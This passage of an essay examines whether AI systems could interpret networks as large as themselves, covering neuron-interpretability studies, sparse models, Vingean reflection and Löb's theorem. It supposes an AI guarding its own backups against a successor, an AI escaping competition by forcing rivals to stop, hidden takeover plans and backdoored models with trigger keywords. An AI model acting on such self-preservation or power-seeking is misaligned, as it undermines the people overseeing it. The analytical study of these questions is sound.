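The blogger thezvi points out that the rise from 1.7% to 90% compares different measures. The first figure measures how well an explanation predicts the neuron's activation, including its often weak activation on ordinary text. The later figures measure whether the things that activate the neuron belong together. A neuron could easily score well on the second measure and poorly on the first. For example, "ships" might correctly describe everything that strongly activates a neuron without predicting which mentions of ships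 do so.

The audit of Qwen3-32B also counts poles instead of neurons. A neuron in such a model can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, and each sign is a pole. If every neuron in a network responded to French when positive and to cooking when negative, every pole would have a single job even though no neuron did.

The two figures for GPT-2 XL are more useful for separating the interpreter's effect from the network's. The network hasn't changed since 2023, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools, better interpreters and an easier standard. Nobody has yet measured how much each contributed. If much of the rise came from better interpreters, some of the decline that OpenAI found in larger networks may have been due to GPT-4's limitations as an interpreter.

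The comparison between 70% for GPT-2 XL and 90% for Qwen3-32B is only weak evidence that larger models are cleaner, because Qwen3-32B is also six years newer and has a different architecture, and the two counts use different units.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks even the new standard is too loose. In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he calls the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and says several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. One of Cammarata's neurons responds strongly to the Titanic, and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines of the period. People can disagree about whether it has one function, because that depends on how strong an activation must be to count and how broad a function can be.

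Nanda also worries that our understanding of a network may be incomplete. In a deliberately silly example described by Hindustan Times, a neuron known to detect pointed objects could still work with a neuron for socks as part of a plan to take over the world. This matters to anyone who wants a guarantee that a network has no such plan. Nanda also argues that a full understanding has to explain how neurons connect into circuits.

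Cammarata accepts some of this. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audit preliminary, and says the percentages depend on the chosen thresholds. He left them in mainly because early readers wanted a number. His employer, Goodfire, which investors valued at $1.25 billion in February, has a commercial interest in the claim that people can understand neural networks. But he was abandoning an explanation he had helped make famous, which people seldom do lightly.

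### The technical paper and an outside check

The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides most of its neurons into groups called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

Tigges and colleagues first set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every token. The loss, which measures how far off the model's predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. They concluded that the strong activations account for most of the neurons' effect on the predictions, and focused on those. They then sorted each neuron's activity into modes, according to which other neurons drive it and which use its output. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. For instance, one neuron's main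 mode relates to Colorado, but it also has a rare mode for tornadoes.

Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a language model that saw only the description then predicted the neuron's behaviour. The model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. In a test similar to OpenAI's demanding one, the researchers removed a neuron and substituted predicted activations. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that a perfect prediction of this kind could have repaired.

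The 95% is weaker evidence than the 73%, because even a vague description can score that highly on the first test. If a neuron responds only to the Titanic, the description "ships" would still distinguish the passages that activate it from random text nearly every time. The 73% depends on how accurate the prediction is for each token. It is an advance on 2023, though the two studies' scores aren't directly comparable.

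Leaving out weak activations is reasonable when describing what a network usually does, but riskier when ruling out rare behaviour, because the loss is an average over many tokens. Setting weak activations to zero could break a behaviour that occurs on one token in a million while hardly changing the average loss. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Two weeks later, work at another company, Anthropic, added support. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates on questions about two unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes "John" more likely, as in John the Ripper and John the apostle. An automated description of what activates the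 neuron doesn't mention John.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This suggests that neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts partly because researchers looked only at inputs. The result doesn't replicate Cammarata's 90%, because the two studies count different things. The John neuron, for example, has two functions if we count what activates it but only one if we count what it adds to the output.

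They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact, so an interpreter can read each one, but editing or removing the fact still requires finding them all.

### Narrower neurons, and more of them

A study that came out before Cammarata's essay gives his claim about size some independent support. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for what they call Rosetta neurons, which behave similarly in networks that different people trained separately. They compared models of different sizes, with up to 30 billion weights for language models and 5 billion for vision models. In larger models, the Rosetta neurons were more selective and came closer to each responding to a single concept, as Cammarata would expect.

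But although the number of Rosetta neurons rose, their share of the network fell, and the other neurons stayed scattered. If a network grew from 10,000 neurons to 100,000, and its Rosetta neurons from 1,000 to 5,000, the interpreter would have 4,000 more neurons that are easy to read and 86,000 more other neurons. Some of those might still be readable, since a neuron can be readable even if it appears in only one network. Dravid and colleagues attribute the pattern to features competing for a limited number of neurons. Each feature gets its own neuron, shares one with other features, or is left out.

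A larger network also has more to explain because it learns features that a small one leaves out. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills that small ones miss* describes a study by researchers at Anthropic, Stanford and elsewhere, who trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion weights and mixed rare tasks into the training data. The small models kept forgetting the rare tasks because the common ones overwrote what they had learned. Larger models mastered the common tasks and had capacity left for the rare ones. So besides dividing "car" into kinds of car, a larger network does things that the smaller one could not do at all, and each of them needs an explanation.

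The best direct count of the parts comes from a pseudonymous group, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. The group took the 2.9% rise in loss from Goodfire's paper as a budget and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep on each token to stay within it. These are the results for models without experts, with the growth in size worked out from the sizes in the second column:

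| Family | Weights | Growth in size | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

In every family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. If these trends are steady, a model with ten times as many weights needs about 1.7 to 4.5 times as many neurons for each token. The families differ so much that any extrapolation to superhuman networks would be a guess.

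The group also found that Goodfire's model looks sparser than it is. Under Goodfire's rule, the model keeps 7.8% of its active neurons, but that figure leaves out one expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the figure is about 18%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens, but the group hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model. It also plans to test the claim that 90% of poles have one main job, but hasn't done so yet.

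Individual neurons may still become easier to read as networks grow. But for labeling all the neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model to take no more effort than in the smallest, each label would have to take a thirty-sixth of the work. Narrower concepts might reduce the work somewhat, but it's hard to see why they would reduce it that much.

Having more neurons to label hardly matters to an AI that can run thousands of copies of itself. Tracing how neurons interact is more of a problem, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of neurons. The smallest Gemma 3 model needs 14,000 neurons for one token, and these form about 98 million pairs. The largest needs 286,000, which form about 41 billion pairs, more than 400 times as many.

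Guarantees also depend on how many neurons remain unexplained, and that number can rise while the percentage falls. If the unexplained share fell from 30% to 3% as a network grew 36-fold, the larger network would still have 3.6 times as many unexplained neurons. Goodfire is betting that the trend towards cleaner networks continues. Goodfire researcher Thomas Fel says in Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that larger models represent concepts more cleanly. But the training technique the company was presenting had so far worked with models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems.

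## When the interpreter and the network grow together

People have become better at reading neural networks while their own brains stayed the same. An AI, by contrast, usually becomes more capable because someone trains a larger or better network, so the change that makes it a better interpreter also gives it more to interpret. It may read its predecessor's network easily but have as much trouble with its own as the predecessor had with its own. Any successor it builds will probably be even harder for it to read.

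### A simple model of growth

The model below is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the numbers in it. Suppose an AI grows by a factor of *g*. The work of interpreting a network of its own size grows by *g*^α, and the amount of useful interpretation it can do in a day grows by *g*^β. In the opening formula, *N* is then *g*^α and *M* is *g*^β, so the time the AI needs to read a network of its own size changes by a factor of

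*N*/*M* = *g*^(α − β)

Suppose an AI that would need one year to read a network of its own size grows tenfold. The table shows how long it would then need to read three networks: its predecessor, one of its new size, and a successor ten times larger still.

| | Its predecessor | A network of its own size | Its successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1, β = 1 | 5 weeks | 1 year | 10 years |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 5 weeks | 10 years | 1,000 years |
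| α = 1, β = 2 | 4 days | 5 weeks | 1 year |

The predecessor always becomes easier to read, because it stays the same while the interpreter improves. Whether a network of the AI's own size becomes easier or harder to read depends only on which exponent is larger. The successor is the hardest to read in every row. Even in the most favourable row, the AI needs as long to read its successor as the predecessor would have needed to read itself.

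In the second row, having each AI read only the generation below it works for just a few steps. The first enlarged AI needs five weeks to read its predecessor, the next needs a year, and the one after that needs ten years. The reading time keeps growing because the difference between α and β adds to it at every step, while staying a generation behind reduces it only once.

The value of α probably depends on the kind of work. In the Gemma 3 family, when the number of weights grew a hundredfold, the number of neurons the model needs per token grew 20.5-fold. That makes α about 0.66 for labelling those neurons, if each one takes the same effort. The number of pairs of those neurons grew more than 400-fold, which makes α about 1.3 for tracing how they interact. So an AI could keep up with labelling the neurons but fall behind on tracing their interactions.

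β is harder to estimate, partly because a larger AI takes more compute to run. A fixed set of computers can run only about a tenth as many copies of an AI ten times as large. Each copy then has to do ten times as much useful work to keep the total the same, which corresponds to β = 0. For β = 1, each copy has to do a hundred times as much.

The AI could also overestimate its own progress. Barez and colleagues warn of feedback loops when AI interpreters help improve the models that later do the interpreting. Such a loop can reinforce existing errors, and scores on interpretability tests can reach the maximum without any real gain in understanding. The AI would then measure a high β even though its actual β was low.

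### Does a larger network need a smarter interpreter?

The model assumes that interpretation is an amount of work, which a better interpreter gets through faster. The rival view, from the forum discussion *New OpenAI Paper*, is that an interpreter only has to pass a fixed threshold of ability, however large the subject network is. One commenter described how OpenAI's neuron labelling could expand into a full interpretation:

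1. Choose a way to divide the network into parts, such as single neurons.
2. Analyse a few parts by hand and record every step.
3. Give GPT-4 the record, some tools for data analysis and access to the weights.
4. Have it analyse all the other parts in the same way.
5. If the results are too many to read, divide them up and start again.

A larger network adds rounds to this procedure, but no single round gets harder.

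Another commenter thought that a smarter mind uses more sophisticated algorithms, so analysing it takes proportionally more intelligence. He compared this to arguing with someone less used to debate, who hears "A and B", or only "A", when he says "if A then B". The other person understands each piece but misses how he combined them. A researcher at a frontier AI company goes further in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), imagining a model whose feats people could not understand even if it tried its best to explain them, just as a 10-year-old could not understand how today's language models work.

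The defender of the threshold replied that one can always make the pieces smaller. "If A then B" means the same as "not A, or B". Someone who struggles with the whole can first learn "not A" as a single idea, C, and then learn "C or B". He applied the same reasoning to layers. Suppose every neuron combines two neurons from the layer below. A neuron in layer 32 then depends on the first layer through more than two billion paths, and nobody could understand it from scratch. But an interpreter that already understands layer 31 only has to understand one more combination of two neurons.

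This reply assumes that the interpreter can replace everything it has understood so far with short summaries that keep whatever the later layers use. If each layer's summaries preserve 99% of that information and the losses accumulate, about 72% is left after 32 layers and 37% after 100. So a deeper network would need more accurate summaries, and the threshold would rise slowly with size after all.

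The opposing view assumes that some mechanisms have no short summary. To understand one, the interpreter would have to keep many parts in mind at once, and the number of parts would grow as networks became more capable. The 10-year-old is a poor example of this, because many 10-year-olds will understand language models at 20. By then they will have gained ability, but also ready-made concepts such as "vector" and "probability", which are summaries of the kind the threshold view depends on.

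Jonas and Kording's chip partly supports each view. It can be summarized well, since an engineer can treat a large group of transistors as one register. But studying transistors one at a time did not reveal such summaries to the researchers. The defender of the threshold allowed for a similar problem when he said that his procedure would fail if every part needed its own kind of analysis, because there would then be no general method to give GPT-4.

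A third commenter predicted that GPT-6 would be able to explain all its own neurons with scores above 0.5. Another doubted that such explanations exist, since neurons can have several meanings. GPT-6 Astra is now available, but the November experiments don't show whether the prediction was right, because the model read only networks far smaller than itself.

The disagreement matters for safety because it affects which AIs people could use to interpret new networks. If the threshold is fixed, people could use an older AI that they have tested for years to interpret every later network. If the threshold rises, only an AI about as capable as the new network could interpret it, and people would have little more reason to trust that AI than the network itself.

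### Approving a successor without predicting it

An AI that understood every part of its successor would still not know everything the successor was going to do. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, explains why using the chess computer Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. So programmers who want a machine that plays better than they do must give up predicting its exact moves.

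A reader of the entry objected that, given enough time, a person could predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its program on paper. An AI with white-box access to its successor can do this quickly, by running the successor on any input and recording the output. But the AI has to decide whether to approve the successor before it can test every situation the successor will meet.

Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), studied how an agent could reason reliably about successors more intelligent than itself. They called this Vingean reflection. MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains that the agent has to reason about its successor abstractly, because if it could predict the successor's actions in detail, it would already be as smart as the successor.

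Deep Blue's programmers did something similar. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Vingean reflection*, points out that they decided to run the program without knowing what moves it would make against Kasparov. They knew how it searched through moves and replies, so they had good grounds for believing that it would play to win. If Deep Blue had examined ten times as many positions, its individual moves would have been harder to predict, but it would have been no harder to work out that it was playing to win. For a property like playing to win, α could be close to zero.

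If a trained network contains a search procedure, nobody wrote it, so the interpreter has to find the procedure before reasoning about it.

Suppose an AI wants to be sure that its successor will never delete the AI's backups. It can do this without foreseeing the successor's plans if it can show two things. The first is that every plan must pass through a part of the network that rejects any plan it recognises as deleting the backups, which depends on how the network is wired. The second is that this part recognises deletion in every form, including letting the storage bill go unpaid. The second is harder to show, because a more capable successor may come up with forms that the AI has never considered.

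*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a much simpler program that surprised people in this way. The program used trial and selection to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. It turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this solution in a simulation that included only the features that seemed relevant. An AI that checks its successor against its own picture of the world could overlook something similar.

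The two also argue that confidence can't be justified until we have the right concepts. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last, but no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950, Claude Shannon described chess as a branching tree of moves and replies, which later allowed programmers to reason about Deep Blue. Nobody yet has a comparable description of how a large language model chooses what to do.

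### Proofs about successors

MIRI studied the strictest case, an agent that acts only on formal proof. Such an agent runs into trouble even when its successor reasons by exactly the same rules:

1. The agent performs an act only if its rules prove that the act is safe.
2. Its successor will also perform any act that the rules prove safe.
3. To approve the successor in advance, the agent has to prove that whatever the rules prove safe really is safe.
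4. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, consistent rules that include arithmetic can prove "if the rules prove X, then X is true" only when they can already prove X.
5. So the agent can approve only those acts whose safety it could already prove, and it can't give general approval for acts that it hasn't foreseen.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that delegation is so demanding because an agent has to affirm in advance every judgement its successor might make, rather than the single judgement needed to approve one action. The paper notes that the problem becomes manageable if the successor may only prove theorems, though this would be of little use to an AI that wanted its successor to act in the world.

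The agent can't solve the problem by trusting its successors without proof. According to *Embedded Agency*, agents that trust their future selves for no reason can put off a task forever, because there is always a later self who could do it.

Logicians have found some ways around the obstacle. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents use them to reason about themselves, and offers two that do not. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes requiring self-modifying programs to supply a proof with each modification, so that people can still prove things about the system as it changes. Both approaches need a precise statement of what to prove. A programmer can write "this function always returns a sorted list" in a formal language, but nobody knows how to write "this network shares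 my goals" as a statement about weights.

MIRI thinks that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs. People choose their successors using track records, interviews and general knowledge of human nature, and they often choose well. So although Löb's theorem blocks a certain kind of proof-based guarantee, it does not stop an AI from trusting a successor if the AI accepts a small risk and can tell that the risk is small.

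### Growing more slowly

If capability grows faster than understanding, one remedy is to slow the growth. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei described a "race between interpretability and model intelligence". Amodei runs Anthropic, which builds frontier models and employs one of the largest teams trying to understand them. He bet strongly that interpretability would provide a reliable "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years, so between 2030 and 2035. But he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. On those dates, reliable interpretability would come three to nine years too late.

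Amodei hoped to narrow the gap by speeding up interpretability and delaying the most powerful systems. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He also argued that export controls on chips could give the United States a lead of one or two years over China, and that it could use part of this lead to work on interpretability before moving on to the most powerful systems. By his own figures, even the smallest gap is longer than that lead, so the plan also depends on faster research. To show how much work remained, he noted that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but believed that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, it had found about 3% of them.

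In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still saw an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. They warn that the gap risks widening as models scale. This is an expert judgement, and they don't measure how fast the gap is changing.

In the growth model, if α equals β, every generation takes the same time to read, so a developer that can pause long enough to read one generation can probably do so for each. If α is larger, each pause has to be longer than the last, and eventually the developer has to stop growing the network to keep up.

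However, the model leaves out the best reason to pause, which is that methods for understanding networks can improve while the networks stay the same, as they have for GPT-2 XL. A pause in building larger models would help less if it also delayed research on these methods, some of which needs better AI interpreters.

### Networks built to be read

A developer could also keep building larger networks but make them easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make small language models trained on Python code easier to read. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, leaving only about 1 weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many neurons.

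To see whether this helped, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while it still performed well, then counted the connections left in the remaining circuit. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

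The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections, few enough to describe in full. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the text, a later part of the network uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

Another circuit determines whether a Python list should end with one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the text so far, and a high average indicates that one list is inside another. Gao and colleagues realized that this method should fail on long lists. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, which could look like a simple list. When they tested this, the model made the mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Few explanations of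 a network have led to such a clear and successful prediction, and it's encouraging that a finding from a readable network also held for unreadable ones.

But the circuits quickly become harder to trace. The main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283, and its other parts add 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily trace the bracket circuit without examples of the task to guide them. They studied three circuits, chosen for looking simple, and spent about a day on each.

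A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. It also finds that a large fraction of all the weights can be explained if the zeros are included. This is less impressive, since a zero needs no explanation and nearly all the weights in the sparsest models are zeros.

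The main drawback is the computing required. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. If each generation of models uses ten times the computing of the last, a sparse model would be two or three generations behind an ordinary one that used the same amount. Gao and colleagues think better methods could reduce the computing needed, but that sparse models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". They also found it difficult to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

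When Gao and colleagues made a sparse model larger but kept the number of non-zero weights the same, it became more capable, and also easier to understand because each neuron had fewer connections. So a network can grow in at least one way without becoming harder to understand.

Other kinds of sparsity may hurt performance less. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits how many neurons are active at a time instead of how many weights are non-zero. In its small models, reducing this limit from 64 to 8 required only about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep performance the same. The paper suggests that readable models may not have to sacrifice performance. However, its models were about as capable as ones that write simple children's stories, and a neuron that is rarely active can still have many connections for an interpreter to trace.

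A developer could also use a sparse network to explain an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing model, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, that model became much more likely to close the quoted text with the other type of mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues suggest using this method for narrow but important kinds of behaviour, such as deception or the pursuit of goals, because explaining everything that a frontier model does would take too many resources. An AI could save effort in the same way if it only needed to check how its successor makes decisions.

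Gao and colleagues expect the circuits for complex behaviour to be so large that people may need AI systems to make sense of them. They suspect that AI interpreters lack good basic units for expressing explanations, and that sparse circuits could supply them. If so, readable networks would help AI interpreters at least as much as human ones. But they also consider the possibility that more capable models perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Sparse training wouldn't help much then, because a network forced to be simple couldn't do the task.

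### An AI without rivals

If a company pauses for two years, or builds models two generations behind the best, a competitor is likely to sell a better product, and nobody will be able to interpret the most capable networks. Amodei thought that if the United States and China reached powerful AI at the same time, geopolitical incentives would make any slowdown "essentially impossible".

An AI without rivals would be in a much easier position. It could stop growing for a century while it improved its methods, or use 1,000 times as much computing power to build a successor it could read. If it expected to last millions of years, like the institution in *AGI and Lock-in*, it would lose very little by waiting. It would also have the strong reason to wait that Salib gives, since a successor with different goals might be its first serious rival.

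This advantage comes from having no competition, so a human organisation without competitors would have it too. If all the leading companies and governments agreed to slow down and could check that the others complied, they would be as free to wait as the AI. The AI might also have more patience and a single set of goals, though even this is uncertain if its many copies develop in different directions.

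An AI would also have to reach this position first. Today's systems have rivals, and the companies that train them decide when to train the next model. An AI could escape competition only by getting far ahead of everyone else, or by persuading or forcing them to stop. It would probably have to make its riskiest improvements before then, while it was still under pressure to hurry. By the time it had time to understand its successors before building them, it might already be the result of several generations of systems that nobody had understood.

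## Limits on any system that reads a network like itself

If no mind can understand its equal, an AI could not understand a network like itself, even with no rivals and a century to work on it. Most people know this idea as the joke that if the human brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. *Modern Adage* (O'Toole, 2016) traced the joke to a 1977 book by George Edgin Pugh, who attributed it to his father, the physicist Emerson M. Pugh, around 1938. Some people credit the biologist Lyall Watson, but O'Toole found no evidence for him before 1980. Today in Science History's *Emerson M. Pugh Quotes* mentions two more candidates, Pat Bahn and Ian Stewart. Quotewise's *If the human brain were so simple that we could understand it* credits the IBM engineer Emerson W. Pugh, but he was born in 1929 and would have been about nine in 1938.

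The joke assumes that as brains become more complex, the difficulty of understanding them always exceeds their ability to understand. That may be true, but the joke gives no reason to believe it.

### Hayek's explaining apparatus

The economist Friedrich Hayek, in *The Sensory Order* (1952), tried to give a reason. He thought of the brain as an apparatus that sorts events into classes, and of an explanation as a model that the brain builds from those classes. His argument runs roughly like this:

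1. The complexity of an object is the number of properties by which the apparatus classifies it.
2. Objects with many properties can combine them in far more ways than there are properties. Ten yes-or-no properties, for example, allow 1,024 combinations.
3. The apparatus must be able to respond differently to each combination, and the number of its possible responses is the measure of its own complexity.
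4. The apparatus is therefore always more complex than any object it can explain.
5. So no apparatus can fully explain another that is as complex as itself, and the human brain can never fully explain its own workings.

Hayek gives the example of a machine that sorts objects by length. Each object has only one length, but the machine must be able to respond to many.

Hayek's argument is weak because he measures the object and the apparatus differently. A row of ten switches has 1,024 possible settings, so its complexity is 10 if we count switches, as in the first step, and 1,024 if we count settings, as in the third. If we count parts for both, an apparatus can represent every combination of ten properties with ten switches, because the combinations all reuse the same parts. For example, a kitchen scale responds differently to thousands of weights but is much simpler than a hamster placed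 on it.

Hayek's second example is a calculating machine that can show numbers up to 999,999,999. He points out that it can't show how many different calculations it can perform. If we count only additions of two different numbers, there are 250,000,000,000,000,000 whose result fits on the display. This number has 18 digits, so the machine can't show it all at once. But it could show the first nine digits and then the last nine to someone who writes them down, so the limit applies to what the machine can display at one moment.

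Even if Hayek is right, a superhuman AI could still explain today's networks. He allows that a more complex brain might explain ours, though it could not fully explain itself. He also thinks people could in principle build a machine that predicts what a brain will do, just as they build calculators whose results they don't know in advance. His argument therefore applies only when a system reads a network as complex as itself, and even then it rules out only a full explanation.

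Hayek distinguishes between explaining the principle on which something works and explaining it in detail. Someone who understands clockwork knows how it can turn a pair of hands at constant speed, but can't tell from this where the hands of a particular clock will be at noon tomorrow. Hayek says the difference is one of degree, and that for most things we can add detail until we have as much as we need. Deep Blue's programmers knew that their machine would play to win. An AI that knew the same about its successor would have an explanation of the principle.

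Hayek thinks nobody can fully explain one mental process without explaining the whole mind, because each process gets its character from its relations to all the others. This is partly true of neural networks, since even the small circuits that Gao and colleagues found have many connections to the rest of the network. But Gao and colleagues could predict one of their model's mistakes without explaining most of the model, so a partial explanation can be detailed enough to be useful.

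### A memory that holds its own description

A simpler argument with a similar conclusion is valid. Suppose an AI's weights take *n* bits (zeros and ones) to write down and are incompressible, meaning that nobody could rebuild them from a shorter description. Suppose also that the AI has *n* bits of memory and nowhere else to write.

1. A memory of *n* bits can be in 2^*n* different states.
2. A complete description of the weights takes up all *n* bits.
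3. To add a one-bit note, such as whether a certain neuron detects French, the AI would need 2^(*n* + 1) states, two for each possible set of weights.
4. It has only half that many, so it can't store both the description and the note.

With three bits, for example, the memory has 8 states and the AI would need 16.

Some descriptions can't be compressed. There are 2^*n* strings of *n* bits but only 2^*n* − 1 shorter strings, so at least one string of each length has no shorter description. Fewer than 1 string in 1,000 can be shortened by more than 10 bits. Trained weights aren't random strings, though, so they can probably be shortened somewhat.

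But an AI can use storage outside its own network. It can keep its weights file on a disk, read one portion at a time and save its notes in another file. If each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters takes one byte, they take up 2.8 terabytes and fit easily on a single hard disk. A model that can take in 200,000 weights at a time, as estimated earlier, would read them in 14 million portions. If ten thousand copies shared the work, each would read 1,400 portions.

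Comparing every portion with every other would be much slower, since there are about 98 trillion pairs. Time, not storage, could therefore be the main obstacle.

Engineers already work this way on large operating systems. No engineer can remember all the code, but they can look up any part and write down what they find. An AI studying itself also has an advantage over a brain, which changes as it learns. The AI's notes about its weights stay accurate unless someone trains it further.

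### Programs that contain their own text

Hayek had another reason to think that full self-explanation is impossible. A complete model of the world would have to include the model itself, and that inner model would have to include another, and so on without end. Programmers have a neat way around this. The following two lines of Python print exactly themselves:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
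```

The first line stores a template with a gap, marked %r. The second line fills the gap with the template itself and prints the result. The template has a gap where a copy of itself would go, so it doesn't need to contain an endless series of copies. Programmers call a program like this a quine.

The logician Stephen Kleene had proved a much more general result, the recursion theorem, in 1938. For every procedure *f* that a computer can carry out on the text of a program and an input, there is a program *e* whose output on any input *x* is *f*(*e*, *x*). So if someone can write a program that analyses other programs, they can also write one that applies the same analysis to its own text.

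A program can have its own text without understanding it, as the two-line program shows by printing itself without any analysis. Kleene's theorem also limits self-prediction. Suppose a program could predict whether any other program will answer yes or no. Someone could then use the theorem to write a program that runs this predictor on its own text and gives the opposite answer. The prediction would be wrong, so no predictor can be right about every program.

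An AI could run into this problem if it tried to predict its next decision and then took the prediction into account when deciding. It would have less trouble predicting a saved copy of itself that never sees the prediction, because it could run the copy and record what the copy does.

### Whether every reader needs a larger one

Some people think superposition makes it impossible for a network to study itself. They argue that a network that stores more features than it has neurons is in effect a larger network packed into a smaller one. It would take a larger network to unpack and understand it, a still larger one to understand that network, and so on.

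The first part of this is plausible, because if superposition is common, a full list of a network's features could well take up more space than the network itself. But a longer list needs more storage, which is much easier to get than a larger system to read the network. For example, many compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions a computer can carry out, translate their own source code. They work piece by piece, so this doesn't take a larger compiler, even when the output is longer than the compiler's own code.

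The regress also assumes that someone must understand each reader before using it. People may have good reason to want this if they fear that an AI interpreter will deceive them, but then the problem is trust. One well-tested interpreter could end the regress if the level of ability needed to read networks is fixed.

More storage doesn't help a system understand a mechanism that has no short summary, because the system could store every part and still not see what the parts do together. So how well an AI could understand trained networks depends partly on whether they have short descriptions.

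### Networks that may have no short description

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, doubt that the most capable trained networks have a short description. They point out that fewer than 100 lines of code, which students can understand, can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Training then produces millions of weights, which nobody understands in the same way.

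Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules can never lose. Nobody knows a short set of rules for judging a Go position, though people have long tried to write one. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that good play in Go depends on a huge number of rules, so a player who knows any small set of them still has a lot to learn from the rest.

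They expect networks with broad abilities to be even harder to compress than Go programs, because the world is full of particular facts. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that one in a famous song is red. Nobody could work out these facts from a general principle. A network that knows as much about thousands of other things has to store all of those facts.

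They also reject a common comparison with physics. Because the atoms in a gas are interchangeable, physicists can describe the gas by its temperature and pressure without following each atom, but each cell in a brain may be unique.

But much of this material may not need a deep explanation. A telephone directory has no short description either, since nobody could work out one person's number from the others, yet anyone can understand how to use it in a minute. A network could similarly combine a few general methods for finding and using facts with a very long list of facts. In Hayek's terms, the interpreter could explain the principle and look up the details as needed.

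This wouldn't be enough to guarantee safety, because the list could contain something dangerous. An interpreter could understand perfectly how one of Goworek and colleagues' poisoned models looks things up and still not know which keyword triggers the gibberish.

There is also evidence that training sometimes makes a network simpler. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes grokking, in which a network seems for a long time only to memorise its training examples, then abruptly begins to answer new questions correctly. When this happens, the shortest description researchers can find for the network usually gets shorter. The network apparently replaces many memorised cases with a more general method.

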